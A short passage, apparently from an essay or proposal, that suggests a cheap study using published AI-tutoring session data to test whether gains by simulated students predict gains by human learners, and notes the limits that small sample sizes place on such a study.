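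A cheaper study could check whether simulated gains predict human ones. Northcutt and colleagues have published their data, which include about 150 sessions for each AI tutor. Researchers could have the same models tutor a simulated student on similar questions, then see whether the tutors that helped it most also helped people most. With so few sessions per tutor, two tutors would have to differ by nearly 4 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The study could therefore show that a simulation is badly misleading, but not that it is precise.
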